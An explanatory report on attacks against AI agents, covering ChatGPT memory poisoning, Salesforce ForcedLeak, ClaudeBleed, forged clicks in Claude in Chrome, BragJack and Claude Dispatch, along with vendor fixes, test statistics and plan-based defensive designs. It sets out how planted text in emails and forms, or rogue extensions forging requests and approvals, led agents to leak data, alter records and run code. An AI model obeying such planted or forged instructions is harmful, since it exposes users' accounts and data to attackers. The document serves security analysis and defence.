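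The lasting version used ChatGPT's memory, which carries information from one conversation to the next. The user shared a file containing planted text, and ChatGPT saved two rules from it that still applied when the user started a new chat. Under the first, ChatGPT looked up a certain email from the attacker whenever the user wrote anything, and followed the instructions in it. Under the second, it saved any sensitive information the user mentioned. The attacker could presumably change these instructions by sending another email with the same subject line.

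OpenAI had tried to keep memory and connectors apart by blocking ChatGPT from using its memory in a chat once it had used a connector. But ChatGPT could still read its memory first and then use a connector, and the attack used that order. Tampering with memory could also cause harm without leaking data. Radware altered a user's stored medical history, which led ChatGPT to give her dangerous advice.

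Radware also designed a way for the attack to spread. ChatGPT collected email addresses from the victim's inbox and passed them to the attacker's server, which sent the same planted email to each. Whether such an attack grows depends on how many addresses each inbox yields, k, and on the share of recipients whose agents read the email and obey it, p. Each victim then leads to

k × p

new victims, as long as few of the addresses repeat. Suppose that an inbox yields 50 addresses. If 1% of recipients fall victim, each victim produces 0.5 new ones on average and the attack dies out. If 4% do, each produces two, and every round is twice as large as the last. These percentages are assumptions, since Radware measured no spread through a real organisation. But p could be high in a company that gives every employee the same assistant and connects it to the same mail system.

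Radware reported the flaw on 26 September 2025 and submitted an improved version three days later, with a claimed success rate of 100%. OpenAI fixed it on 16 December.

OpenAI had earlier stopped ChatGPT from altering web addresses, because attackers could use altered addresses to carry data out. Radware's attack used addresses prepared in advance, which ChatGPT did not need to alter. In a second round of repairs, OpenAI restricted which links from emails ChatGPT may open, as reported in Particle.news' *Radware’s ‘ZombieAgent’ Bypasses ChatGPT Fixes, Forcing New OpenAI Restrictions*.

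### A sales enquiry that reaches the customer database

Salesforce's Web-to-Lead feature lets a company put an enquiry form on its website, where strangers can fill it in, and stores each submission as a sales lead. In September 2025 Noma Security published ForcedLeak, an attack that began with this form. According to Paganini (2025), in *ForcedLeak flaw in Salesforce Agentforce exposes CRM data via Prompt Injection*, the attack affected only organisations that used Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents, and had Web-to-Lead switched on.

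The attacker submitted the form with instructions in one of its larger text fields. The instructions had no effect until an employee asked Agentforce about the lead, as a salesperson would before calling a new customer. The agent then gathered other records from the database and sent them out. SC Media's *New Salesforce AI agent vulnerability enables data compromise* lists email addresses, information on planned sales and historical records among the data at risk.

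Salesforce restricted where data could go, but its list of approved destinations still included a web domain whose registration had expired. An attacker who took over that domain could receive the stolen records there, so such lists need maintenance.

The Hacker News (2025) reported the flaw's severity as 9.4 out of 10 on the standard scale. According to Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data*, Noma reported the flaw on 28 July, and by 8 September Salesforce had secured the old domain and stopped its agents from sending output to untrusted addresses. Hackread also relayed the advice to search existing leads for unusual submissions, which was sensible because a planted lead could sit in the database for months before anyone asked about it.

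These fixes closed a route for sending data out, but attackers could still submit instructions through the enquiry form, since a company can't stop strangers from writing in it without losing the enquiries. In April 2026, OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026) recorded that another company, Capsule Security, had found more leaks through public forms, both in Agentforce and in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. Salesforce and Microsoft patched those as well.

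### Anthropic's defences and its tests of them

On 26 August 2026, three weeks after Zenity's presentation, Anthropic made Claude in Chrome available on all its paid plans and published new test results. Anthropic does not mention Zenity in the announcement, but the results are its main public evidence that attacks of this kind have become harder.

It describes three defences. The first is training, for which Anthropic keeps a library of attacks from its own automated attackers, outside testers and monitoring of real use. Anthropic adds any new attack that succeeds against a current model.

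The second is a set of probes, detectors trained to scan what a tool returns, such as the text of an email. When a probe finds a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user.

The third is the automatic approval mode's action classifier, which can block an action even if the planted text has misled Claude.

The table also includes results from a test Anthropic published in November 2025. All rates are shares of the attacks that reached the model, because an agent sometimes finishes its task without opening the planted page.

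| Anthropic's test | Model | Success rate without added safeguards | Success rate with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025, automated attacker | Opus 4.5 | 8.0% | 1.4% |
| August 2026, attacks from professional testers | Opus 4.5 | 17.6% | 16.7% (probes of November 2025) |
| August 2026, attacks from professional testers | Opus 5 | 3.8% | 0% (probes and classifier) |
| August 2026, attacks from professional testers | Fable 5 | Not given | 0.3% (probes and classifier) |

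On the August test, the attack success rate without added safeguards fell from 17.6% for Opus 4.5 to 3.8% for Opus 5. The safeguards stopped all the remaining attacks on Opus 5. According to Anthropic, the few attacks that succeeded against Fable 5 were all in low-severity scenarios.

The published figures don't separate the effect of the newer probes from that of the classifier. The older probes lowered the rate for Opus 4.5 by less than one percentage point, so the classifier may account for most of the reduction. That would matter to anyone who chooses "Skip all approvals", since the zero figure does not apply in that mode.

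Anthropic's system card for Opus 5, the safety report published with the model, describes a browser test with 129 scenarios. TechFeed, a Japanese site, reports an attack success rate of 3.70% without safeguards and zero with them. This is probably the test in the August announcement, or a close version of it. Since 3.70% of 129 is not a whole number, Anthropic must have counted several attempts per scenario. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported the zero without mentioning that it depended on safeguards outside the model, and its headline overstates the result.

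Zero successful scenarios out of 129 would still be compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%, by the usual rule of thumb (3 divided by the sample size, for 95% confidence). That estimate assumes the scenarios are a random sample of possible attacks, but attackers look for whatever works.

Anthropic ran the test on its own product with a set of attacks collected beforehand. TechFeed reports Anthropic's warning that fixed tests may overstate resistance, because an attacker who fails can study the refusal and write something else. The two results for Opus 4.5 show how much the success rate depends on the attacks. With the safeguards of November 2025, 1.4% of attacks succeeded in the first test and 16.7% in the second. The attacker in the first test was a program, though it did adapt its attacks, with 100 attempts per environment. The comparison is rough because Anthropic's methods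 may have changed in other ways. Still, a reader of the November figure would have badly underestimated what skilled people could do to the same model a few months later.

Repeated attempts also raise the risk. VentureBeat reported Anthropic's results for an earlier model, Opus 4.6, operating a computer through its graphical interface. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and 78.6% of attacks had succeeded by the 200th attempt. If attempts were independent, about 86% would have succeeded by the tenth (1 − 0.822^10), so evidently some scenarios resisted every attempt while others needed only a few. The safeguards available in February 2026 lowered the 200-attempt figure only to 57.1%. The same model resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, so the setting mattered as much as the model.

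Schneier on Security's *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes results from a test supplied by the security firm Gray Swan. Attackers succeeded within 15 attempts in 2.0% of cases against Opus 5, 16.5% against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0% against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. With a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Even at that low rate, a criminal who sent one planted email to each of 10,000 users whose agents read it would expect about 20 successes.

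Gray Swan's test depends less on Anthropic than the browser test does, but it does not test Claude in Chrome with the extension's probes and classifier. Outside tests of the extension have had less favorable results. Anthropic tried to fix a different attack on AI browsers that the security company LayerX reported in October 2025, but the fix did not fully stop it, according to ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover New BioShocking Attack That Tricks AI Browsers*.

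Anthropic's announcement reports no retest of Zenity's email chain against the new defences. Some of them should help. A newer model may recognise the email as an attack, and a probe may flag it before Claude acts. The classifier should also flag Claude opening Drive when the user asked only for a summary of her mail. The theft from Gmail is harder for the classifier to catch, because the copying took place inside a single script that appeared to do something trivial. Anthropic's examples of what the classifier checks include navigation and typing, but not scripts.

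## When another program can give the agent orders

An attacker who can send requests directly to the agent does not need to hide text in an email or an invitation. The attacker sends an ordinary request through the channel meant for the user's requests, and the agent carries it out with the user's access.

Users of Claude in Chrome normally type their requests in its side panel. The extension also accepted messages from pages on claude.ai, Anthropic's own website, so that the site could walk new users through a first task. Other browser extensions, such as ad blockers and coupon finders, can add scripts to the pages a user visits, including those on claude.ai. These scripts have the same origin as Anthropic's own, so checking which page a message came from doesn't show who wrote the script that sent it.

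Between December 2025 and July 2026, three security companies reported ways to misuse this entrance. Anthropic tightened the checks along the way, and each time something remained unchecked:

| Period | What Claude in Chrome checked | What it did not check | Who could give Claude orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until January 2026 | The message came from claude.ai or one of its subdomains | Which subdomain | Any website the user visited |
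| Until May 2026 | The message came from claude.ai itself | Which program on the page sent it | Any extension running on claude.ai |
| Version 1.0.70, May 2026 | The user approved the action, if approvals were on | Which program sent the message, and how the session began | The same extensions, if they could avoid the approval |
| Versions 1.0.72 to 1.0.80, May to July 2026 | The task was on a fixed list | Whether a person had clicked | The same extensions, for listed tasks only |

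### ShadowPrompt: orders from any website

Koi's *ShadowPrompt* describes the widest of these openings. The extension accepted messages from any address ending in claude.ai. One of these messages, meant for new users, carried a prompt that Claude ran as if the user had typed it. One of the addresses hosted a CAPTCHA written by another company, Arkose Labs. An old version of the CAPTCHA was still online, and a flaw in it let outside websites run scripts at that address.

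In Koi's demonstration, a malicious page used Claude to obtain a lasting access token for the victim's Gmail, Drive and contacts. The victim only had to visit the page. Updating the extension afterwards would not cancel a token an attacker already held.

Koi, which sells software for monitoring browser extensions, reported the flaw on 26 December 2025. Anthropic confirmed it the next day, and on 15 January it released a version that accepted messages only from claude.ai itself. Anthropic closed the report on 27 January but reopened it two days later because people with older versions remained exposed until Arkose Labs repaired the puzzle, which it did on 19 February.

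Koi praised Anthropic for acting quickly. In the same weeks, Anthropic rejected Zenity's reports about planted text. It probably treated the two differently because Koi had found an ordinary programming mistake with a clear fix, while Zenity's attack began with the model's judgement.

### ClaudeBleed: orders from another extension

The January fix restricted access to one origin, claude.ai, but any extension allowed to run on that site still had access. On 27 April 2026 LayerX reported that such an extension could send Claude any prompt, and named the flaw ClaudeBleed. In its tests, a small extension made Claude share a Drive file with an outsider, copy code from a private GitHub project, and send email. The extension also made Claude summarise the last five emails, send the summary to an outside address, and delete the sent message.

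Claude asked for confirmation before sensitive actions, but this gave little protection because the rogue extension could answer for the user through the same channel it used to send the forged request. LayerX found that Claude eventually accepted repeated agreement, even when it had asked for something more specific.

Claude consistently refused to share an organisation's Drive files with outsiders until LayerX changed the labels on the page to make the sharing button seem harmless. This requires a script on the Drive page as well as on claude.ai, and an extension with that access could presumably press the button without Claude's help.

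LayerX stresses that its extension declared no special permissions. This is slightly misleading, because an extension must still list the sites where its scripts run, and users can find claude.ai on that list. But few users look, and access to an AI company's website seems much less alarming than access to Gmail.

Anthropic replied on 28 April that it already knew of the problem and that the next release would remove the part of the extension that received these messages. According to LayerX, version 1.0.70, released on 6 May, did not remove it but added an approval step in the side panel. This was useful because Chrome isolates the panel from web pages, so another extension cannot click the panel's buttons.

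But in "Act without asking" mode, the agent didn't need approval, and the original attack still worked. LayerX also reported that a rogue extension could open a separate session in that mode, even if the user had chosen "Ask before acting". The new version still accepted messages without verifying which program sent them.

### The forged click

Later in May, Anthropic stopped outside callers from supplying their own text. Callers could then only start one of nine tasks written into the extension, including ones that read Gmail, the latest Google Doc or the calendar. The list was a real improvement, as The Hacker News said, because a rogue extension could no longer tell Claude to forward a file to a stranger.

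On 21 May the security company Manifold Security reported that a script could still start those tasks. The extension waited for a click on a certain button on claude.ai, then opened the task specified by that button. Browsers record whether a click came from a person or a script, but the extension did not check, so it treated a script's click as the user's own.

In the default mode, the attack works only if the victim has another extension that can run scripts on claude.ai and clicks a real approval in the side panel before Claude reads anything. If she has switched on "Act without asking", no approval is needed and the task runs at once. Manifold rated the flaw 7.7 out of 10 with approvals on and 9.6 with them off.

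The approval is a real obstacle, but a user may misread the request because it appears in Claude's own panel, in Anthropic's wording, and is for something Claude often does. A saleswoman who had asked for nothing might wonder why a request to open her mail had appeared. If she had just started some other task, she might well click Allow.

The higher rating seems too high for what Manifold demonstrated. Manifold ran its script from the browser's developer console on claude.ai, and The Hacker News doesn't describe any data reaching an attacker. But an extension could plausibly run the same script, and it could do harm by changing data without sending any out. TechRadar's *The bypass is still six lines of JavaScript* lists modifying Salesforce leads among the nine tasks.

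### The permission setting in a web address

Manifold's other report was about the approval step. The extension's side panel is a web page with its own address, and a setting in that address could make the panel start without asking for permission. A red warning appeared only once the session was running.

According to The Hacker News, no outsider could reach this setting directly because only the extension could build the address. Manifold worried that a later bug might expose it. A forged click could then open a session with approvals already off, even for a user who had never chosen that mode.

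This is hard to reconcile with LayerX's account from two weeks earlier, in which a rogue extension could start such a session in version 1.0.70. Anthropic may have closed that path when it restricted outside callers, or the two companies may have used different paths. Either way, LayerX's experience makes a later bug of this kind seem plausible. Manifold proposed that the panel always start in the asking mode, whatever its address contains.

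### Why Anthropic closed both reports

Anthropic acknowledged Manifold's reports within a day and then closed them. It closed the one on forged clicks because it was already tracking the underlying problem under ClaudeBleed, which it said "remains open pending a complete fix". It classed the one on the web address as informative, arguing that the extension uses the setting only for tasks the user has already told it to run unattended.

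Companies often close duplicate reports, which doesn't necessarily mean they have dismissed the problem. Before 9 June, Anthropic had marked the internal report that was supposed to cover the fix as resolved. But on 7 July Manifold examined version 1.0.80, eight releases after the one it had reported, and found the relevant code identical. The Hacker News unpacked the same version and confirmed that both weaknesses remained.

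Anthropic's reason for closing the other report accurately describes how the extension is meant to work, but it doesn't address Manifold's point about what happens if another part of the extension fails.

As of 14 July, Anthropic had not released a patch or responded publicly. No report of a later fix for the forged click has surfaced, but that is weak evidence that the flaw remains. Anthropic rebuilt the side panel as a Cowork session in August and may have replaced the code. A company that relies on the extension should ask Anthropic whether the flaw has been fixed. In the meantime, turning off "Act without asking" and removing unneeded extensions with access to claude.ai lowers the risk.

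### Why comparing actions with the request doesn't help

The classifier in Anthropic's automatic approval mode checks actions against the request, so it probably cannot detect a forged request. This is an inference, since neither Anthropic nor the security companies have published a test of it.

Suppose a rogue extension starts the fixed task that reads Gmail. The forged request is word for word the same as a genuine one, and so are the actions that should follow, so when Claude opens the inbox, the action matches the recorded request. If the classifier allows 99% of genuine mail summaries, it will allow about 99% of forged ones. Anthropic could make the classifier stricter, but it would then block genuine and forged requests equally often. To distinguish them, the classifier would need information from outside the conversation, such as whether a person had clicked.

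The probes that scan incoming content for planted instructions have a similar limit, because there may be no planted text. Anthropic's August results concern planted instructions, so the zero success rate of attacks against Opus 5 does not show how well it resists forged requests.

The classifier should do better when the attacker can write any prompt, as in ClaudeBleed. It might stop an action that looks harmful no matter what the prompt says, such as emailing a summary of the inbox to a stranger and deleting the sent copy. But people have reasons to send summaries to outsiders, and the attacker can invent one in the prompt.

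Ax Sharma, head of research at Manifold, said after ClaudeBleed that monitoring agents at the level of prompts is "fundamentally insufficient", according to a CSO Online article reposted on longform.social. Manifold sells security products, but the argument above supports his claim where requests are forged.

### How to verify who made a request

Cross-site request forgery is a similar problem in web development, and Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) reports comparable attacks on several browser agents. Sites commonly defend against forgery by putting a secret value in their own forms and rejecting any command that arrives without it. The same-origin policy prevents other sites from reading the secret.

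Such a secret would have helped against ShadowPrompt, where the order came from outside claude.ai. It helps much less against a rogue extension, whose script runs inside the page and can read what the page holds. LayerX recommended that claude.ai sign its messages to the Claude extension. That would work only if the rogue script could neither read nor use the signing key.

Manifold proposes a simpler fix, in which the extension rejects any click that a script generated. The researchers say this takes one line of code. It would stop the attack as Manifold demonstrated it, but a rogue extension that controls the page could still try to trick the user into clicking without knowing what she was starting, for example by relabelling the button.

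A more dependable arrangement is to have the user confirm the request somewhere other programs cannot reach, in words that name the action. Claude in Chrome's side panel is such a place when approvals are on. LayerX also recommended making each approval valid for one specific action and only once, so that approving an inbox summary would not also permit sending it.

This is somewhat less convenient for the user, and it conflicts with tasks that run on a timer while she is away. She has to approve those tasks in advance, and the agent has to keep a record of her approval that no other program can alter, so a setting in a web address is a poor place to store it.

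### BragJack: the same weakness in five products

In September 2026 the security company Forever Security published BragJack, a set of attacks in which one browser extension took control of AI assistants in five products. The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants* (2026) lists the products as Gemini in Chrome, Perplexity's Comet, Microsoft Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome.

In each product, a model on the company's servers decides what to do, and a component in the browser carries out the commands. That component accepts commands from a web page that the company controls. Forever Security's extension took over such a page and sent its own commands. The extension needed only the ability to change web pages and network traffic, which ad blockers commonly have.

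Forever Security calls the technique "prompt forcing". According to Clubic's *Des chercheurs ont réussi à détourner les fonctions IA de Chrome*, the attacker gives the request directly to the assistant instead of hiding it in content the assistant might read. In the test on Comet, the assistant summarised the five latest emails in an account and sent the summary to another address.

The results differed by product:

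| Product | What the extension could do | Bounty paid |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Chrome | Read files on the computer, take screenshots, switch on the camera and microphone | $7,000 |
| Comet | Control the agent, read files, take screenshots, list browsing history | $7,000 |
| Edge | Control the agent | $5,000 |
| Opera Neon | Control the agent | $900 |
| Claude in Chrome | Control the agent | $600 |

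Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, and Microsoft fixed the Edge flaw in July. The public catalogue of software vulnerabilities lists both, with severity ratings of 8.8 for Chrome and 4.2 for Edge. It does not list the findings on Comet, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, which rest on Forever Security's own account. Ankura (2026) says that the vendors have patched the flaws.

According to Ankura, attackers could reach Claude in Chrome through a trusted marketing page that could pass prompts to the side panel. ShadowPrompt, ClaudeBleed and the forged click all used features meant to introduce new users to the product. Clubic's *Une simple extension peut détourner votre IA et voler vos données* reports that the attack on Edge also went through a marketing page. The attack on Comet went through a test site that the company had protected less well than its main one. Companies evidently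 guard the chat window more carefully than the demonstrations around it, although both can start the agent.

All of these attacks except ShadowPrompt need a malicious or compromised extension in the browser. An extension with access to every website can already read the user's Gmail and click buttons there without any AI, so the agent mainly saves the attacker work.

The agent matters more when the extension has access only to claude.ai. On its own, the extension could steal the user's conversations and act in her Claude account, but through the agent it could also reach Gmail, Drive and any other site where she is signed in. Connected accounts multiply access in the same way.

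Playtech's *Breșă în Claude pentru Chrome*, a Romanian news report, says Google announced a ban on Chrome extensions that manipulate AI assistants. Such a ban would not stop an attacker who takes over a legitimate extension and sends its users a malicious update.

### Claude Dispatch: from the browser to the computer

In November 2026, Forever Security described an attack that extended beyond the browser. Claude's Dispatch feature lets users send tasks from a phone to Claude Desktop, an app that can work with files and run commands on their computer. In *ThisBash Escape*, Weizman reports that Dispatch also accepted tasks from an ordinary signed-in session on claude.ai. A browser extension that controlled the claude.ai page could therefore send tasks to the desktop app as the user.

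In the test, the extension asked Claude to install a software package. Claude at first held back because the package was unfamiliar, but went ahead after a reassuring follow-up that also appeared to come from the user. Claude's requests for approval appeared on the web page the extension controlled, so a script could click "Allow". The package then opened the Calculator app, a harmless stand-in for whatever an attacker might run.

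Approvals were on throughout this attack. They failed because Anthropic had put them where the attacker could answer them, unlike the approvals in Claude in Chrome's side panel.

The attack works only if the victim is signed in to both claude.ai and Claude Desktop, has Dispatch switched on, and has left the app open on a computer that is awake. The Hacker News' *Malicious Browser Extensions Could Use Claude Dispatch to Run Code* (2026) notes that the researchers reported no real attacks and ran the test on a single computer. They say an extension on a home computer could also reach a work laptop signed in to the same Claude account. They did not demonstrate this, but they have seen personal Claude accounts with Dispatch switched on at their customers' offices.

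Forever Security reported the flaw on 14 May. Anthropic accepted it as valid five days later and closed it as a duplicate of a problem it had found itself. The researchers say Anthropic told them on 13 October that it would retire Dispatch, aiming for the end of that month. In early November, the researchers said the attack still worked. According to Anthropic's help page, the feature was closed to new users, but some existing users could keep it for now.

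A signed-in web session shows whose account is in use, but Weizman argues that it does not prove the user authorised a command on her computer. Any program that controls the page can use the same session. He says two other Claude features, Claude Code Remote Control and Cowork sessions, allow the same attack, but his report includes no test of either.

The claim about Cowork matters most for connected accounts, because a Cowork session can use the user's connectors as well as her browser. If Weizman is right, an extension on claude.ai could give orders to an agent with access to her Gmail, Calendar and Drive, including accounts she is not signed in to in that browser.

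## Prewritten workflows: what they prevent and what they expose

A prewritten workflow limits what an attacker can ask an agent to do. After ClaudeBleed, Anthropic restricted outside callers to nine tasks with fixed instructions. Malwarebytes' *Claude for Chrome flaw could let rogue extensions access your Gmail* (2026) points out that this did not control which programs could request those tasks. A workflow's protection depends on who wrote its instructions, who may start it, and what outside content the agent reads while running it.

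Claude in Chrome has four types:

| Type | Who writes the instructions | Who may start it | Outside content the agent reads | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed task | The vendor | The user, with a click | Whatever the task opens, such as new emails | The built-in Gmail task |
| Saved shortcut | The user | The user, by name | Pages and messages on the subject | "Prepare my next meeting" |
| Scheduled task | The user | A timer | Whatever has arrived since the last run | A weekly clean-up of promotional mail |
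| Multi-service automation | The user or the vendor | The user or a timer | Content from every service involved | Evening preparation for the next day's meetings |

Scheduled tasks and multi-service automations can overlap. According to the user newsletter Claude AI Unleashed, any task in the side panel can repeat daily, weekly or monthly. Anthropic suggests a nightly run in which Claude reads the calendar, gathers background from email threads, flags meetings that need preparation, and books a room if one is missing.

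In all four types, only the instructions stay the same. A workflow the saleswoman wrote a year ago still reads new emails from strangers every night.

### The case for deciding the actions in advance

Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) make the best case for restricting agents in this way in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*. They doubt that an agent free to attempt any task can offer reliable guarantees while it and its defences depend on current language models. They propose designing agents so that untrusted content, once read, cannot cause any consequential action. Two of their designs resemble prewritten workflows.

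In the action-selector pattern, the model only translates a request into an action from a fixed list. A customer service agent might only be able to fetch a link to the customer's last order or direct her to the password settings. The results never go back to the model, so text planted in an order or an email can't influence it. This severely limits the agent, which can't summarise emails because it never sees them.

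The plan-then-execute pattern lets the agent read results but fixes its choice of actions beforehand:

1. The model reads the user's request and nothing from outside.
2. It writes a plan, which is a list of the tool calls it will make.
3. The agent then carries out those calls and no others.
4. The model can use what it reads to fill in details that the plan left open.

For the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe", the plan has one call that reads today's calendar and another that sends an email to John Doe's address. An instruction planted in a calendar entry can't add another email or change the recipient, because the plan already contains the address. But it can change the email's body, so the boss might receive a false schedule.

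Beurer-Kellner and colleagues find a larger gap in their example of an email and calendar assistant. A user might ask it to tell her regular collaborators that she will be on holiday. The assistant has to search her mail or calendar to identify them, so the plan can't contain their addresses, and planted text may influence the choice of recipients. If she asks for a reply to an attacker's email, hidden text in that email could make the assistant look up confidential information and put it in the reply as invisible characters, which even a careful user could approve.

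Still, this assistant loses little usefulness by following the plan. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think it very unlikely that the choice or order of its actions should depend on what an email contains.

A list of permitted tools gives much weaker protection than a plan with the details filled in. For example, an assistant might be allowed only to find and move files. Planted text could still cause it to find sensitive files and move them to a public network drive.

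Both designs assume that the request is genuine. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues set aside hostile requests to the email assistant because a user gains nothing by attacking an assistant that has only her own access. But a rogue extension lacks that access and can gain it by posing as her. The action-selector pattern would at least limit the extension to the predefined list of actions.

### The nine tasks in Claude in Chrome

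The nine tasks follow the action-selector pattern only at the start, when a caller picks a task from the list and can't add any text to it. Anthropic fixed the wording of each request, but apparently not the steps Claude takes to carry it out. As The Hacker News (2026) describes, the side panel opens with the matching prompt loaded, and Claude works through it as it would any other prompt. It reads pages and decides what to do next.

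The Hacker News divides the nine tasks into three practice prompts for new users, three tasks for DoorDash, Salesforce and Zillow, and three for Google's Gmail, Docs and Calendar. IT-Branschen's *Security flaw in Claude for Chrome could trigger AI workflows* gives the fullest account of four of them. The entries for DoorDash, a food delivery service, and Zillow, a property site, are inferences from Anthropic's early demonstrations, which eWeek's *Claude-for-Chrome Pilot* describes.

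| Task | What Claude reads | What Claude changes | Likely harm from a forged start alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three practice prompts | Not reported | Not reported | Unknown |
| DoorDash | Probably menus | Probably the shopping cart | A nuisance, unless Claude places the order |
| Zillow | Probably property listings | Probably nothing | Little or none |
| Gmail | The latest emails | Unsubscribes from promotional mail | Lost subscriptions |
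| Google Docs | The latest document and its comments | Nothing reported | Little or none |
| Google Calendar | Events and free times | Creates meetings | Unwanted meetings |
| Salesforce | Sales leads | Updates leads and converts them into opportunities | False sales records |

The Hacker News describes the three Google tasks as the ones that read the user's data, but at least two of them also take actions. The calendar task can create meetings, according to Clubic's *Claude pour Chrome*. The Gmail task goes further, because Claude clicks the unsubscribe links inside promotional messages, according to TechRadar.

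Those clicks could give an attacker an opening, because a task that seems to involve only the saleswoman's inbox can also take Claude to a stranger's site. Anyone can send her a fake newsletter with an unsubscribe link to their own website. If Claude follows the link, the attacker learns that the task has run, and Claude may read a page the attacker wrote.

The restriction to nine tasks still removed the worst of what ClaudeBleed allowed, since none of the tasks with a reported purpose shares Drive files or copies private code. Malwarebytes was therefore wrong in July 2026 to list sending email and copying GitHub projects as current dangers, since both belonged to the earlier flaw.

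### Starting a read and obtaining the data

If a rogue extension starts the Docs task and the saleswoman approves it, Claude opens her latest document and reads the comments. The answer appears in her side panel, which the extension can't read. The attacker has made Claude read the document but still needs a way to get the data.

If the attacker has planted a comment in the document, Claude might follow its instructions and send the document's contents somewhere. The attacker would be using a forged request to start the task and indirect prompt injection to get the data out. Claude could still refuse the injected instruction.

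The August 2026 redesign may also let the rogue extension read Claude's answer. Anthropic announced that a conversation started in the browser can now continue in Claude's web app, which is on claude.ai, where the extension runs its scripts. This risk is speculative. No published report tests it, and the redesign may have removed the nine tasks.

The Salesforce task is different because the attacker doesn't need to collect anything. A lead is a possible customer, and converting it into an opportunity marks it as a deal for the sales team to pursue. If Claude converts leads that nobody has checked, the damage occurs as soon as it saves the records. Managers may then expect sales that won't happen, and salespeople may waste time on those leads.

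TechRadar describes this task as modifying leads "without asking". That description fits only people who had turned approvals off.

### How workflows raise the stakes

Although prewritten workflows restrict an attacker's requests, they also give him four things that he would otherwise have to find or arrange.

The built-in tasks are the same in every copy of the extension, so an attacker knows in advance which valuable accounts they use. One opens Gmail, for example, and another changes Salesforce leads. The attacker in GeminiJack had to guess what employees would search for. With a built-in task, an attacker can forge one trigger and try it on every user, though it will achieve little if the user isn't signed in to the service.

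Many workflows also have standing approval, meaning the user agreed once and every later run relies on that agreement. A task that runs at midnight is of little use if it has to wait for someone to approve it. The web-address setting that switched off permission checks existed for this reason, as TechRadar reports that it was meant only for Anthropic's scheduled tasks.

Users often aren't watching while a workflow runs. Anthropic advertises that Claude can finish a task in the background while they do something else, yet its *Claude for Chrome permissions guide* advises them to stay close when the work involves money, important files or messages sent in their name. During the day, they may stop Claude if it opens an odd page, but they can't supervise a task that runs while they sleep and would only learn of the problem in the morning, if at all.

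Finally, the agent may read planted text midway. The saleswoman approved the workflow before the attacker's email existed, so her approval says nothing about whether that email is safe. A schedule also gives the attacker a new chance every day. In the Gray Swan test, a single attempt against Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time. Over 250 nightly runs with one planted email each, the chance of at least one success would be

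1 − 0.998^250 ≈ 39%

if the attempts were independent. They aren't, since an email that fails once will probably fail again, so the real figure for a lazy attacker is much lower. A persistent one can change the text each time.

An attacker can also practise, because anyone can install the extension and try planted emails against the built-in Gmail task until one works, then send that one to real users. Anthropic's August tests don't measure this. @IT's *Claudeがブラウザを自律操作する「Claude in Chrome」一般提供* reports that the professional testers wrote their attacks against an older model, Opus 4.7, and that Anthropic ran each of the 129 scenarios ten times per configuration. Attacks rehearsed against the current model and the exact task should work better than attacks written against an older model. A shortcut that a user wrote herself is harder to rehearse against, because outsiders don't know its wording.

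### A nightly workflow under attack

Suppose the saleswoman schedules this task to run at ten every night: "Read today's customer emails, update the matching Salesforce leads, and book any meetings that customers asked for." She has turned approvals off so it can finish without her. On a normal night, Claude reads the new mail, notes in Salesforce that a customer wants a revised price, finds a free hour in her calendar, and sends the customer an invitation.

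Suppose a rogue program starts the task at three in the afternoon. This would require a further flaw, because the forged click reached only the nine built-in tasks, and no one has shown it starting a task that a user wrote. Claude would update the same leads and book the same meetings seven hours early, and the attacker would receive nothing. If the task runs again at ten, Claude may book a meeting twice. This is only an annoyance, because the saleswoman wanted every one of these actions anyway.

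A planted email does more damage, and the simplest kind contains no hidden instructions for the probes to detect. The attacker poses as a customer and writes that his company has chosen another supplier. Claude marks the lead as lost, as it should if the message were true. A person could fall for this too, but the saleswoman might notice the unfamiliar address or call the customer to check.

In a more ambitious version, the email asks for a meeting and contains hidden text telling Claude to put a summary of other customers' negotiations in the invitation. If Claude obeys, the invitation delivers the summary to the attacker overnight. Claude may well refuse, and a probe may flag the email first, but with approvals off, there are no other safeguards. If she had chosen the automatic mode, the classifier would be checking an invitation to someone who had asked for a meeting, which is what she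 told Claude to send. It is hard to say whether the classifier would flag the summary in the invitation's description.

An attacker who could both plant the email and start the task would control the timing. He could start the workflow a minute after sending the email, before the recipient had a chance to delete it.

An enforced plan would help considerably. The plan would let Claude read mail, leads and the calendar, update a lead, and create a meeting. Planted text could then enter through three accounts, and the data of those three accounts would be within reach, but the only exit route would be the invitation. By the earlier count, that makes

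3 × 3 × 1 = 9

routes for a leak, compared with 64 for an agent that can use all four of her accounts freely. The routes for a harmful change fall from 16 to 3 × 2 = 6, because Claude can write only to Salesforce and the calendar. If the instructions are fixed but no software enforces the plan, both counts stay where they were, since the agent still has every tool.

The invitation remains the weak point because the guest's address comes from the email. The company could allow only guests who are already in Salesforce, but it would have to exclude leads that no employee has checked, because a stranger can get into Salesforce by filling in the enquiry form on the company's website. Giving every invitation the same title and description would be simpler, and the guest would learn little beyond the time of the meeting.

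Neither measure stops the false message about another supplier. That attack uses an action the workflow has to permit, and its information can be checked only by a person or against an independent record.

### When a fixed workflow is safer than a free prompt

Against an attacker who can send requests to the agent, a fixed workflow is nearly always safer than a free prompt, because he can only start tasks that already exist. Against planted text, fixed wording by itself offers almost no protection. An unattended workflow with approvals off may well be more dangerous than a request the saleswoman types herself and watches. For the workflow to be safer against both attacks, four conditions should hold:

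1. Only the user, or a timer that she set, can start it. Besides having the side panel always start in the asking mode, Manifold makes two recommendations that go some way towards this, according to Antipov (2026), in *Расширение Claude научили читать чужую почту*. Only a real click inside the panel could change the mode, and scheduled tasks would receive their extra permissions through an internal message whose sender the extension verifies.
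2. Software outside the model holds the agent to a plan. The plan should fix recipients and destinations before the agent reads anything from outside, or restrict them to a list that outsiders can't join.
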